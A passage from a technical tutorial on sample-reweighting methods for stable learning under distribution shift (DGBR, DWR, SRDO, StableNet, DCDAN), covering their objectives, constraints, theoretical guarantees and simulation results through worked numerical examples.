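For the photographs, about 250 artificial rows fall into each of the four combinations. There are 450 real cows on grass, so an accurate classifier gives a cow on grass a probability of 250/700 = 0.357 of being artificial, and the ratio is 0.556. For a cow on sand, the probability is 250/300 = 0.833 and the ratio is 5. With an accurate classifier, the method also finds the right weights for the blood tests and for the three features $A$, $B$ and $C$, because shuffling breaks every kind of dependence at once.

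An unsuitable classifier can make the method useless. For the photographs, half of the real rows and half of the artificial rows have $S=1$, and the same is true of $V$, so neither input alone helps tell real rows from artificial ones. Logistic regression with only $S$ and $V$ as inputs would therefore return a probability of 0.5 for every row, and every weight would be 1. Adding the product $S \times V$ as a third input solves this.

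*Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) makes the same point in general for a closely related method from causal inference: the classifier's inputs and loss determine which kind of balance the weights achieve. The method shuffles only the treatment column, since the paper studies one treatment at a time. A single shuffled data set is not perfectly balanced, so the method averages the weights from several shuffles. The paper also proves that a better classifier gives less imbalance, so an analyst can choose between classifiers by their error on held-out rows. The balancing loss and the covariance objective have no comparable built-in test.

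As with inverted propensity scores, small errors matter most for the rare samples. If the classifier estimates 0.9 instead of 0.833 for cows on sand, the weight rises from 5 to 9. Xu and colleagues recommend an alternative that fits the weights directly. With $P$ the distribution of real rows and $Q$ that of shuffled rows, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[w(x)^2]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[w(x)].$$

For a combination with real share $p$ and shuffled share $q$, the expression is $\tfrac12pw^2-qw$, which is smallest at $w=q/p$. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising the mean squared error of the weights.

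### Kernel dependence and random cosines

One can also keep the idea of covariance but apply it to many functions of each feature. As Arbour and colleagues show, a single expression covers both cases:

$$\left\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\otimes\psi(Z)]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z)]\right\|.$$

If $\phi$ and $\psi$ leave the features unchanged, this quantity is the size of the ordinary covariance. If they are the rich sets of functions that belong to a kernel, the square of this quantity is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). A kernel measures the similarity between two values. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones.

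HSIC is large when pairs of samples that are similar in one feature also tend to be similar in the other. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) gives the standard estimate,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ and $L$ hold the similarities of all pairs of samples in the first and second feature, and $H$ subtracts the averages. To use it as an objective for weights, one replaces each plain average with a weighted one.

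For features with few values, a simpler kernel that equals 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise is enough. HSIC is then the sum, over all combinations of values, of the squared gap between the actual frequency and the frequency under independence. The four gaps in the photographs are 0.2 each, so HSIC is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, and the weights of 0.556 and 5 reduce it to zero. For the blood tests, HSIC is 0.095 even though the covariance is zero. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that HSIC is zero exactly when the two features are independent, provided the kernel is "characteristic", meaning it can distinguish any two distributions. Both kernels used here are characteristic.

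The raw HSIC value depends on the kernel and the spread of the features. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) divides $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$ by the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Z)$ before comparing networks. On one artificial data set, networks whose features were more dependent on each other lost more accuracy under the shift. For the photographs, the normalised value is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Covariances also depend on scale, so analysts should standardise the features first. Otherwise, a feature measured in units ten times smaller contributes a hundred times as much to DWR's objective.

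Cost is the main obstacle. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) writes the estimate as sums over pairs of samples, which shows that the work grows with the square of the sample size. With 10,000 samples, each feature needs a matrix of 100 million similarities. Zhang and colleagues rejected HSIC for StableNet for this reason and used random Fourier features, functions of the form

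$$h(x)=\sqrt2\cos(\omega x+\varphi),$$

with $\omega$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. The average of $h(x)h(x')$ over many draws equals the Gaussian kernel. A handful of these functions can therefore stand in for the matrix of similarities, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of samples.

StableNet draws five functions for each feature and minimises the squared covariances between them. Each pair of features contributes 25 covariances instead of one:

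$$L_{\text{RFF}}(w)=\sum_{j<k}\;\sum_{a=1}^{5}\sum_{b=1}^{5}\operatorname{Cov}_w\big(u_a(Z_j),\,v_b(Z_k)\big)^2,$$

where $Z_j$ is the $j$-th feature, and $u_a$ and $v_b$ are the random cosines.

Most of these functions detect the shortcut in the blood tests, because a cosine's value at zero usually differs from the average of its values at −1 and 1. But if $\varphi$ is close to $\pi/2$, the function is nearly a sine, its values at −1 and 1 cancel, and it misses the shortcut just as plain covariance does. With several randomly drawn functions, it is unlikely that all of them miss it. Zhang and colleagues consider five sufficient and note that more functions give a more accurate measure but require more computation. They also used NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts, to compare StableNet with a version that removed only linear association. The full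 version did better, so the features of an image network do seem to have nonlinear dependence that matters.

The weighted covariance formula that Zhang and colleagues print multiplies both factors by the weight, so the weight is squared in the product. For $S$ and $V$ in the photographs, this formula gives −0.11 instead of zero at the correct weights of 0.556 and 5. Weights of about 0.75 and 3.3 bring it to zero, but they leave 64% of the photographs on grass labelled "cow", against 36% on sand. The ordinary weighted covariance avoids this problem because it uses each weight only once.

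Like the simpler objectives, HSIC and the random cosines can miss dependence among three or more features when they are applied to pairs. In the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$, every pair is independent, so every pairwise measure is zero. SRDO is the only one of these methods that targets the joint independence of all the features.

### Why the weights need constraints

All these methods require non-negative weights. With a negative weight, a larger error on that sample would lower the training loss, which could then fall without limit. DGBR keeps its weights non-negative by writing each one as the square of another number and optimising that number. SRDO's weights are ratios of probabilities, so they cannot be negative.

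The sum of the weights also has to be constrained, usually to $n$ or 1. Otherwise, setting every weight to zero would make all the weighted covariances and the weighted training loss zero, whatever the model had learned. DGBR and DWR penalize the squared difference between the sum and its target, while StableNet enforces the target exactly.

The third constraint limits the sum of the squared weights, because a few very large weights would make the model depend on a few samples and reduce the effective sample size. In the photographs, the mean squared weight is 1 without weighting and 2.78 at full balance. If an analyst caps it at 2 and keeps both animals and both backgrounds equally common, the rare photographs can have a weight of at most 4, which leaves the common ones at 0.67. With these weights, the weighted share labelled "cow" is 58% on grass and 42% on sand, so some of the shortcut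 remains.

This limit also helps choose between solutions, since many sets of weights can make the features uncorrelated. Kuang and colleagues prove that DWR has a unique solution if the penalty on squared weights is strong enough, but the penalty may favour a solution that an analyst doesn't want. Suppose every photograph gets a weight of 1.8 except the camels on sand, which get 0.022. The four combinations then count as 810, 90, 90 and 10 photographs, the covariance is zero, and 82% of the photographs are labelled "cow" on both backgrounds. The mean squared weight is only 1.78, well below the 2.78 of the balanced solution and very close to the minimum for zero covariance. But the 450 camels on sand now have almost no influence, and the model learns about camels mainly from the 50 photographs of them on grass.

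A further constraint prevents this by keeping the weighted average of each feature at its original value. With this constraint, the only solution for the photographs is weights of 0.556 and 5. SRDO has the constraint built in, because shuffling a column does not change its average.

DGBR and DWR fit the weights and the regression coefficients in one optimisation, so a sample's weight depends partly on how well the model predicts its label. The optimiser can lower the total loss by shifting weight from photographs with wrong labels to photographs with correct ones. The weights then depend on the labels as well as the features, and the probability of the label given the features changes in the weighted data. When the features are fixed, one can avoid this by computing the weights first, without the labels, and then training the model.

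SRDO separates the two steps for linear regression, but Shen and colleagues modify it for logistic regression. Logistic regression already gives more influence to samples with predicted probabilities near 0.5, which would disturb the balance. They therefore divide each weight by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the prediction of a preliminary model. Samples with very confident predictions would get very large weights, so they suggest leaving those samples out.

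### Cost, data and a rule for choosing

The costs below are for $n$ samples and $p$ features, with $m$ random functions for each feature.

| Objective | Dependence it can remove | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss (DGBR) | differences in averages, for binary features | $np^2$ per step | joint dependence of three or more features |
| Squared covariances (DWR) | linear association within pairs | $np^2$ per step | curved and joint dependence |
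| Density ratio (SRDO) | all dependence | training one classifier on $2n$ rows | whatever the classifier fails to learn |
| HSIC | all dependence within pairs | $n^2p^2$ per step | joint dependence |
| Random cosines (StableNet) | most dependence within pairs | $np^2m^2$ per step | joint dependence, and some curved dependence by chance |

DGBR's autoencoder compresses the features to $d$ dimensions, which reduces the computation to $npd$. With StableNet's five functions, the random cosines take about 25 times as much computation as plain covariances.

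The objectives also differ in how much data they need. Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on simulated data with ten features in five pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair. They added a small error to the linear model in the direction that most harms ordinary least squares, then measured the total error in the estimated coefficients. SRDO did worse than least squares with 500 samples (3.42 against 3.24), but better with 2,000 (2.81 against 3.18) and 10,000 (2.76 against 3.17). Weighting reduced the bias from the wrong model but added random error, and with 500 samples the added error was larger than the reduction in bias.

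DWR worked with fewer samples in a different simulation, where the linear model left out a product of three stable features. With ten features and 1,000 samples, it reduced the error in the coefficients of the shortcut features from 0.33 to 0.11. Its advantage shrank quickly as the number of features grew. With 2,000 samples and a somewhat weaker shortcut, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.05 with ten features, from 0.43 to 0.26 with twenty, and only from 0.66 to 0.61 with forty. An image network produces hundreds of features, so the ten-feature results are weak evidence of how well the weights would work there.

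Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 samples with ten features, five of them stable. SRDO identified the stable features better in most settings. DWR worked when the outcome included a simple polynomial term, but failed when a small neural network generated the outcome and the shortcut was strong.

These results suggest a rule for choosing:

- If there are only a few features with few values, and every combination occurs often enough, count the combinations and use the product formula. No optimiser is necessary.
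- If the final model is linear, or there are only about a thousand samples, use covariances. Add squares or products of features where there is reason to expect curved dependence, and keep each feature's average fixed.
- If there are several thousand samples and no more than a few dozen features, use the density ratio with a flexible classifier, and choose the classifier by its error on held-out rows. Shen and colleagues' own tests used between 10 and 56 features.
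- If a network supplies hundreds of features, use random cosines, because HSIC is too slow and an accurate density ratio is hard to learn in so many dimensions.

The weights should be checked with a different objective from the one that produced them. HSIC on a random subset of a few thousand samples can reveal nonlinear dependence that covariances don't capture. A new classifier that still separates the weighted real rows from shuffled ones reveals joint dependence that no pairwise measure can detect.

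## What the theory guarantees

Weights that make features independent are only useful if a model trained on the weighted data then ignores the shortcut. A short probability argument proves that a linear model does so when the features are fixed, the weights are perfect and the data is unlimited. Finite samples and imperfect weights weaken this result. There is also the objection raised at the start, that a flexible enough model with unlimited data would not need weights at all.

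### The independence argument

Let $S$ be the stable features, $V$ the shortcut features, $Y$ the label and $\tilde P$ the weighted distribution. In their paper on DGBR, Kuang and colleagues assume that the label depends on the features only through $S$, so that $P(y\mid s,v)=P(y\mid s)$. If the weights also make the features mutually independent, then

$$\tilde P(y\mid v)=\sum_s \tilde P(y\mid s,v)\,\tilde P(s\mid v)=\sum_s P(y\mid s)\,\tilde P(s\mid v)=\sum_s P(y\mid s)\,\tilde P(s)=\tilde P(y).$$

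The first step splits the samples that share a value of $V$ according to their stable features. The second step holds because the weights depend only on the features, so samples with the same features get the same weight. Weighting therefore does not change the share of each label among them, and by assumption that share depends only on $S$. The third step uses the independence of $S$ and $V$. The result no longer contains $v$, so the shortcut carries no information about the label.

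This is why, in the weighted cow photographs, the share labelled "cow" is the same on both backgrounds.

The argument requires $S$ as a group to be independent of $V$ as a group, though stable features can stay correlated with each other. It isn't enough for each shortcut feature to be independent of each stable feature separately. Kuang and colleagues prove that, if every combination of features occurs, some set of weights brings the balancing loss to zero and makes the features independent. They do not prove that every set of weights with zero loss makes the features independent, so the method may find one that doesn't. In the earlier example, where $C$ is usually present exactly when $A$ and $B$ differ, all eight combinations occur and the loss is zero before any weighting. An optimiser that started from equal weights would stop at once and leave the shortcut in place.

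Moraffah and colleagues use the same argument to make a stronger claim, that the features DCDAN learns are the ones with the highest causal contribution to the label. Their proof assumes that each learned feature is either causal or spurious. They do not show that training produces such features, and a network can learn features that mix the two. Their overlap assumption also requires that, for any input, each binarised feature could take either value. The simpler of their two binarisation rules sets a feature to 1 whenever the network's output is at least zero. The input then fully determines the feature, so the assumption fails if taken literally. Their second rule sets the feature at random, partly to make overlap more plausible.

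### The smallest sufficient set of features

Xu and colleagues describe weighting as a way of selecting features. They call a set of features a stable variable set if it predicts the average label as well as all the features together:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X].$$

The minimal stable variable set is one from which no feature can be removed without breaking this equality. In the photographs, it contains only the shape. If the label equals a function of some features plus noise independent of all the features, the minimal set consists of the features in that function.

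The minimal set is unique if the training distribution has overlap, which Xu and colleagues call strictly positive density. Without overlap, there may be several minimal sets. For example, if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, shape alone and background alone would each be a minimal set, and we couldn't tell from the data which one to keep.

Once the weights have made the features independent, the method fits a linear model by weighted least squares. The weights also give each feature an average of zero, so the coefficients separate:

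$$\beta_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_w(X_i,Y)}{\operatorname{Var}_w(X_i)}.$$

If $X_i$ is outside the minimal set, the average label is some function $f$ of the other features. The weighted covariance is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}_w(X_i,Y)=\mathbb{E}_w[X_i\,f(X_{-i})]-\mathbb{E}_w[X_i]\,\mathbb{E}_w[f(X_{-i})]=0,$$

because $X_i$ is independent of all the other features, written $X_{-i}$. The function $f$ can be as curved as one likes, so the linear model rejects every shortcut even when it describes the true relation badly.

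The guarantee for stable features is weaker. Xu and colleagues prove only that, for each feature in the minimal set, some independence weights give it a nonzero coefficient. Other independence weights can give it a coefficient of zero, as in the blood-test example, where the weights left a linear classifier with nothing to use. In that example, weights that made low values rarer than high ones would reveal the effect. Xu and colleagues call such failures very rare, but any effect that is symmetric around the average can cause one.

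The definition relies on the average of $Y$, so it suits squared loss and binary cross-entropy, where the average label is the best prediction. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which can depend on different features from the average. Labels such as cow, camel and horse have no meaningful average, and Xu and colleagues leave classification with more than two classes to future work.

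The theorem on coefficients covers only least squares, but a short argument extends it to logistic regression. In the weighted distribution, $V$ is jointly independent of $S$ and $Y$. Cross-entropy is convex in the model's score, so its average over the values of $V$ is at least as large as the loss at the average score. Replacing $V$ with its mean therefore never increases the expected loss, and the best linear score has a coefficient of zero on $V$. The argument also holds for several classes and, like the theorem, assumes given features and perfect weights.

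### Finite samples and imperfect weights

With real data, both the regression coefficients and the weights contain errors. Xu and colleagues bound the resulting distance from the ideal coefficients. Without constants and smaller terms, their bound is

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{w_{\max}}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\Lambda}+\frac{B^2C^2}{\Lambda^2}\right)+\frac{\epsilon^2M}{\Lambda^2},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda-\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|X\|^4}.$$

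Here $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ the number of features, $w_{\max}$ an upper limit on the estimated weights and $\sigma$ the size of the noise in the label. $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector, and $C$ is an upper limit on the error of the best linear fit. The mean squared error of the weights is $\epsilon^2$, and $M$ is a constant for given ideal weights. The smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix is $\lambda$, which is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others.

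The first term comes from fitting the regression on finitely many samples and shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The second comes from errors in the weights, so more data reduces it only if the weights also improve. An objective that removes only linear association may leave this error in place regardless of sample size.

The bound applies only if $\Lambda$ is positive, which is demanding. Suppose all $d$ features take the values −1 and 1. The feature vector then always has length $\sqrt d$, perfect weights give $\lambda=1$, and the condition becomes $\epsilon<1/d$. With ten features, the typical error of the weights, which average 1, must be below 0.1, and with 500 features it must be below 0.002. The condition can fail even with the two features of the cow photographs. If SRDO's classifier returns a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.833 for cows on sand, as in the earlier example, the typical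 error after rescaling is about 0.6, above the limit of 0.5.

Kuang and colleagues give a different bound for DGBR, on the model's expected loss instead of its coefficients. They hold the weights fixed and train the rest of the model. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(\hat f)\le L(f^*)+R+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}+2\,\ell_{\max}\sum_x|\Delta_x|.$$

$L(f^*)$ is the lowest loss the model class can reach, $R$ grows with the size of the network, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest expected loss on any input. $\Delta_x$ is the gap between the weighted frequency of a combination and the frequency it would have under independence. For the cow photographs, the sum of these gaps is 0.8 without weights, 0.4 with weights of 3 and 0.78, and zero when the weights fully balance the data.

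This bound concerns $L$, the loss in an imaginary domain where the features are independent and keep their weighted frequencies, rather than the loss in the target domain. The bound is also loose. With 17 features, 50,000 samples, one hidden layer and every limit on the size of the parameters set to 1, $R$ is about 1.14, while a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. The bound also uses the full number of samples, even though unequal weights make averages noisier. At full balance, the 1,000 photographs have an effective sample size of 360.

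### When combinations are missing

Kuang and colleagues' limit on the imbalance that missing combinations can cause, mentioned earlier, is for weights that count every existing combination equally. With $p$ binary features there are $2^{p-1}$ combinations that contain feature $j$, and half of these also contain feature $k$. The worst case is that all $m$ missing combinations contain $j$ but not $k$. Among samples with $j$, the share that have $k$ then rises above one half, while among samples without $j$ it stays at one half. For $m$ up to $2^{p-2}$, the difference is

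$$\alpha=\frac{2^{p-2}}{2^{p-1}-m}-\frac12 .$$

With two features and no cows on sand, this gives 0.5, because all cows but only half the camels stand on grass.

The bound soon becomes useless as features are added. Seventeen binary features have 131,072 combinations, so a dataset of 50,000 samples is missing at least 81,072 of them. That is more than half, so the bound is 1. The bound falls to 0.1 only if no more than 10,923 combinations are missing, which takes about 326,000 samples even when all combinations are equally likely.

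The lemma states these values as equalities, but the proof shows only that they are the worst case. A difference of 1 requires two features that always agree, which leaves all 65,536 combinations in which they differ empty. A simple table of the two features would show this. If each of the 50,000 samples were 17 independent coin flips, about 89,500 combinations would still be empty, but the typical difference between two shares would be only about 0.004.

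A small example with three features shows that the equality is wrong. If the data contain only the four combinations with an even number of features present, half of the combinations are missing, so the lemma gives a difference of 1. The actual difference is 0, because each feature is present in half the samples whether or not another one is. The count of missing combinations can thus greatly overstate the imbalance between pairs. Features can also be completely dependent when every pair is perfectly balanced, since any two of the features here determine the third.

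Kuang and colleagues also average the worst case over random samples, and report that this average falls with more samples and rises with more features. Their calculation assumes that every way of dividing the samples among the combinations is equally likely, which is not true of samples drawn from one fixed distribution.

They expect DGBR's autoencoder to help because fewer dimensions have fewer combinations. They cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that $n$ points can be mapped into a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ while changing the squared distances between them by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. The lemma does not show that an autoencoder finds such a map, or that every combination of the compressed features occurs. For 50,000 samples, $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ is above 40 even at the loosest tolerance the lemma allows, so the lemma guarantees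 no reduction for 17 features.

### Would a flexible model need weights?

The theorems of Xu and colleagues also support the main objection to weighting. Every set that contains the minimal set, including the set of all features, is a stable variable set. A learner that can represent any relation and has unlimited data is therefore optimal in every target domain with the same possible inputs, even if its features include all the shortcuts. In the cow photographs example, with the label coded as 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", unweighted ordinary least squares on both features gives the shape a coefficient of 0.8 and the background a coefficient of zero.

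A related result holds for finite data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study models that are well-specified, which means that some setting of the parameters gives the true relation. They prove that ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data has an excess loss in the target domain of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

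and that no other method improves on this by more than a constant factor. The Fisher information matrices $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how precisely one sample from the source or target domain determines the parameters.

In linear regression with two standardised features, the trace depends only on their correlation in each domain. If the source correlation is 0.8, the trace is 2 when the target correlation is also 0.8, 5.6 when it is 0, and 9.1 when it is −0.8. Reversing the correlation in the target therefore makes the excess loss about 4.6 times as large, but the excess loss still falls to zero as the sample grows.

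This weakens one of the arguments for DGBR. Kuang and colleagues reason that their weighted logistic regression should learn the true relation with enough data because maximum likelihood does. But maximum likelihood learns the true relation only if the model is well-specified, in which case the weights are unnecessary.

One reply is that real models are misspecified. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the input space, so it matters which regions count most in training. As described earlier, Kuang and colleagues designed DWR for linear models that leave out a curved term $g(S)$. If the included features are uncorrelated, the shortcut's coefficient then approaches

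$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V,g(S))}{\operatorname{Var}(V)}.$$

In the blood-test example, the risk of disease is $0.1+0.8S^2$, so $g(S)=0.8S^2$ and the coefficient is 0.8 × 0.178/0.232 = 0.61. Independence makes the covariance zero. Shen and colleagues prove a related link between unstable predictions and collinearity (strong linear association among the features).

The mean squared errors below are for predicted risks in that example, assuming unlimited data. In the second domain, doctors do the opposite, ordering the second test for 10% of patients with abnormal values and 90% of those with normal ones.

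| Model | Source domain | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no weights | 0.145 | 0.520 |
| Linear, independence weights | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Linear with $S^2$ added, no weights | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Weighting prevents the large error when the link reverses, but it makes predictions worse in the source domain. Adding the missing term works better in both cases. Misspecification is therefore a reason to use weights only when nobody knows which term is missing and no more flexible model is available.

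Flexible models can be misspecified too. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) analyse kernel ridge regression, which covers models from simple lines to very rich classes of functions. They prove that the fitted function approaches the class's best approximation to the true function, and that the weights determine which inputs it must fit well. If the class contains the true function, so that the model is well specified, every weighting leads to that function. If it does not, as when the true function jumps and the class contains only smooth functions, the weights still matter with unlimited data. They add that a model with very many parameters is closer to being well specified.

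These results favour importance weights. Ge and colleagues also prove that weighted maximum likelihood is optimal for certain kinds of misspecification if the density ratio is bounded above. Independence weights are the density ratio for a domain in which all features are independent, and the real target domain may be quite different. In other domains, a linear model trained with them does not use the shortcut, but its remaining error can change with the distribution of the stable features.

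A second reply is that nobody has unlimited data. Ge and colleagues' result covers finite samples, but only when the sample size exceeds a threshold that grows polynomially with the number of parameters, and their main theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. They argue that modern networks are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified, but these networks often have more parameters than samples and a loss with many minima, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training is optimal for them.

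Scarce data is also a problem for weighting. Yu, Cui and colleagues point out in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) that weights rarely make features perfectly independent in finite samples, and that making stable features independent of each other reduces the effective sample size too far. The loss multiplies with each pair of linked features. If ten features form five unrelated pairs, each as strongly linked as shape and background in the photographs, balancing all five reduces 10,000 samples to an effective size of about 60. Yu and colleagues alternate between weighting and selecting a small set of features, so the weights don't have to make the stable ones independent of each other. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) instead averages sample weights to reduce the variance.

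### Tests on simulated data

Simulations can test these arguments because the researcher knows which features are stable. To test DGBR, Kuang and colleagues generated 20 to 80 binary features, 40% of them stable, and drew training sets of 1,000 to 4,000 samples. The label depended on some stable features directly and on products of others. They created the shortcut by selecting samples, keeping each one with probability $r$ if its shortcut features matched the label and with probability $1-r$ otherwise. The bias rate $r$ was 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85 in training and varied across the test sets.

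Selection depends on the label and the shortcut together, which violates the theory's own assumption. With a single shortcut feature and $r=0.85$, selection multiplies the odds of a positive label by 5.7 when the feature is present and divides them by 5.7 when it is absent. If the stable features alone give a probability of 0.6, selection changes it to 0.89 with the shortcut and 0.21 without it. If they give 0.99, it stays between 0.95 and 1.

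DGBR's error still varied less across the test sets than the error of logistic regression, with or without an autoencoder. Balancing without the autoencoder also improved on plain logistic regression, but by less than the full method did. Kuang and colleagues attribute this success to the stable features, which are an important factor in the label, so controlling for them removes part of the false link. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ambiguous labels.

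In a second experiment, they let selection depend on the shortcut and on a combination of stable features, which satisfies the assumption. The methods ranked in the same order as before. The stable features fully determined the label, so a logistic regression that included the right products of features would have needed no weights. They did not report this comparison, and the test mainly supports the reply that weights help when the model is misspecified.

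Xu and colleagues also tested predictions when comparing SRDO and DWR, using 10,000 training samples with five stable features and five others. The outcome was a linear function of the stable features plus either a product of three of them or the output of a small neural network. Sample selection made two of the other features correlate with the outcome's noise-free value. Selection depended only on the features, so the relation between features and outcome stayed the same in every environment. Each method ranked the features, and a small neural network then learned from the top five. They tested this network in ten environments, five with the correlation in the same direction as in training and five with it reversed.

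SRDO and DWR found the stable features more reliably than eight other selection methods, including the lasso and random forests. Their predictions also had the lowest average error and varied least between environments. The five stable features come first in all eight rankings that Xu and colleagues list for SRDO. Stronger shortcuts made the task harder for every method.

They also varied how many of SRDO's top-ranked features the final network received. The error across environments was lowest with five, and adding shortcut features increased it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the extra features should have done no harm, so this is direct evidence that weights can help in practice. It does not show which of the two replies explains the result, because the final network had only two hidden layers of five units each and may have been too simple as well as short of data.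 Every method also had the advantage of selecting exactly as many features as were truly stable, a number nobody knows in a real problem.

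## Training the weights and the network together

The theorems so far assume fixed features, but a network's features change with every update. Finding perfect weights after each of thousands of updates would be far too slow, so DGBR, DCDAN and StableNet alternate between small changes to the network and small changes to the weights. They differ most in what the weight update minimises. DGBR and DCDAN include the classifier's loss, which can push the weights in the wrong direction, while StableNet leaves it out.

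### DGBR

DGBR has three sets of parameters: the sample weights $w$, the autoencoder's parameters $\theta$ and the coefficients $\beta$ of a logistic regression. The encoder turns a binary input $x$ into a shorter vector $\phi(x)$, from which the regression predicts the label. Kuang and colleagues minimise the weighted logistic loss

$$\sum_i w_i\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-2y_i)\,\phi(x_i)\beta}\big)$$

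over all three sets at once. They also set upper limits on the balancing loss, on the autoencoder's reconstruction error and on the size of the parameters.

The balancing loss uses both original and encoded features. Each original feature serves in turn as the treatment. The method sets that feature to zero, encodes the others, and learns weights that balance the encoding between examples with and without the treatment. If the treatment is grass, the photographs with grass and those without it stay the same two groups throughout training, and only their encoded averages change. The original features here are a fixed list of binary inputs, which an image network doesn't have.

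Each round updates $\beta$, then $w$, then $\theta$, holding the other two fixed. Without the limit on reconstruction error, the encoder could bring the balancing loss to zero by giving every sample the same vector. The reconstruction term multiplies each sample's error by its weight before squaring, which squares the weight too. In the balanced cow photographs, a cow on sand has nine times the weight of a cow on grass, so its reconstruction error counts 81 times as much.

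To analyse the method, Kuang and colleagues also define a variant that stops updating the sample weights after some rounds and then trains only the encoder and the regression. Both versions predict with only the encoder and the regression, because a new sample needs no weight.

### DCDAN

DCDAN applies the balancing loss to the representation of an image network. Moraffah and colleagues state its objective as

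$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,J_i(\theta)+\lambda_1\,G(\theta,w),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for all the parameters of the network, and $J_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on image $i$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. $G$ is the balancing loss, with each learned feature as the treatment in turn, and $\lambda_1$ sets its importance. The algorithm takes a gradient step on $\theta$ with the weights fixed, then a step on the weights with $\theta$ fixed, and repeats this until the objective stops changing or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

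A treatment must be either present or absent, but learned features are continuous, so DCDAN turns each feature value $z$ into an indicator. The simpler rule sets the indicator to 1 if $z\ge0$ and to 0 otherwise. The other rule sets it to 1 at random, with probability

$$\min\!\big(1,\max(0,\tfrac{z+1}{2})\big),$$

which is 0 for $z\le-1$, one half for $z=0$ and 1 for $z\ge1$. The indicators only decide which images count as treated. The averages that $G$ compares use the original continuous values.

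Thresholding makes it hard to train by gradients because a small change in $z$ almost never changes the indicator. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show how to change the network's groups. Moraffah and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold when computing the loss but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. Suppose a feature has the value 0.1 and the gradient of the loss with respect to its indicator is 0.3. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step lowers the feature by 0.03. The indicator stays at 1 for three steps and switches to 0 at the fourth, when the feature reaches −0.02. The estimator is a heuristic, since its gradient is not the true gradient of the loss, and a step can increase the loss.

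Because $G$ also depends on $\theta$, the network can lower it even if the sample weights stay fixed. If the network multiplies all its features by 0.1, the indicators stay the same and $G$ falls to a hundredth of its value. The final layer can then multiply its coefficients by 10 to keep the predictions the same. Standardising the features before computing $G$ would prevent this.

The objective has three constraints on the weights:

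$$w_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_i w_i^2\le\lambda_2,\qquad \Big(\sum_i w_i-1\Big)^2\le\lambda_3.$$

These limits keep the weights from becoming negative, very unequal or all zero. If the weights sum to 1, the effective sample size is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, so a limit of $\lambda_2=0.001$ guarantees an effective size of at least 1,000. The 1,000 cow photographs have an effective size of 360 at full balance, so reaching full balance requires $\lambda_2$ to be at least 0.0028. Moraffah and colleagues tried values between 0.0001 and 0.1, and the smallest would need at least 10,000 images.

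Plain gradient descent does not keep the weights within such limits, so a program has to either move them back after each step or add the constraints to the objective as penalties. With penalties, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ become coefficients, and larger values make the constraints stricter instead of looser.

The printed objective also divides the loss by $n$, although the weights already sum to about 1. With 1,000 images, an average loss of 0.5 contributes only 0.0005, so the balancing term dominates even when $\lambda_1$ is small. Making the weights sum to $n$ would fix this. Moraffah and colleagues tested $\lambda_1$ from 0.005 to 1 on two tasks, and accuracy rose and then fell as $\lambda_1$ increased.

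DCDAN uses no data from the target domain, although its title presents it as unsupervised domain adaptation. That term usually means training on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, while training without target data is usually called domain generalisation. DCDAN's "virtual target domain" is the source data with new weights, so it is the same whatever the real target looks like. Moraffah and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no access to target data, and that plain ResNet-50 is the only other method in their comparison with this restriction. For every method, they report the best result from a search over settings. If they judged "best" by accuracy on the target images, target labels influenced the choice of settings.

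To classify a new image, DCDAN runs it through the network once, with neither weights nor indicators.

### Features that are never negative

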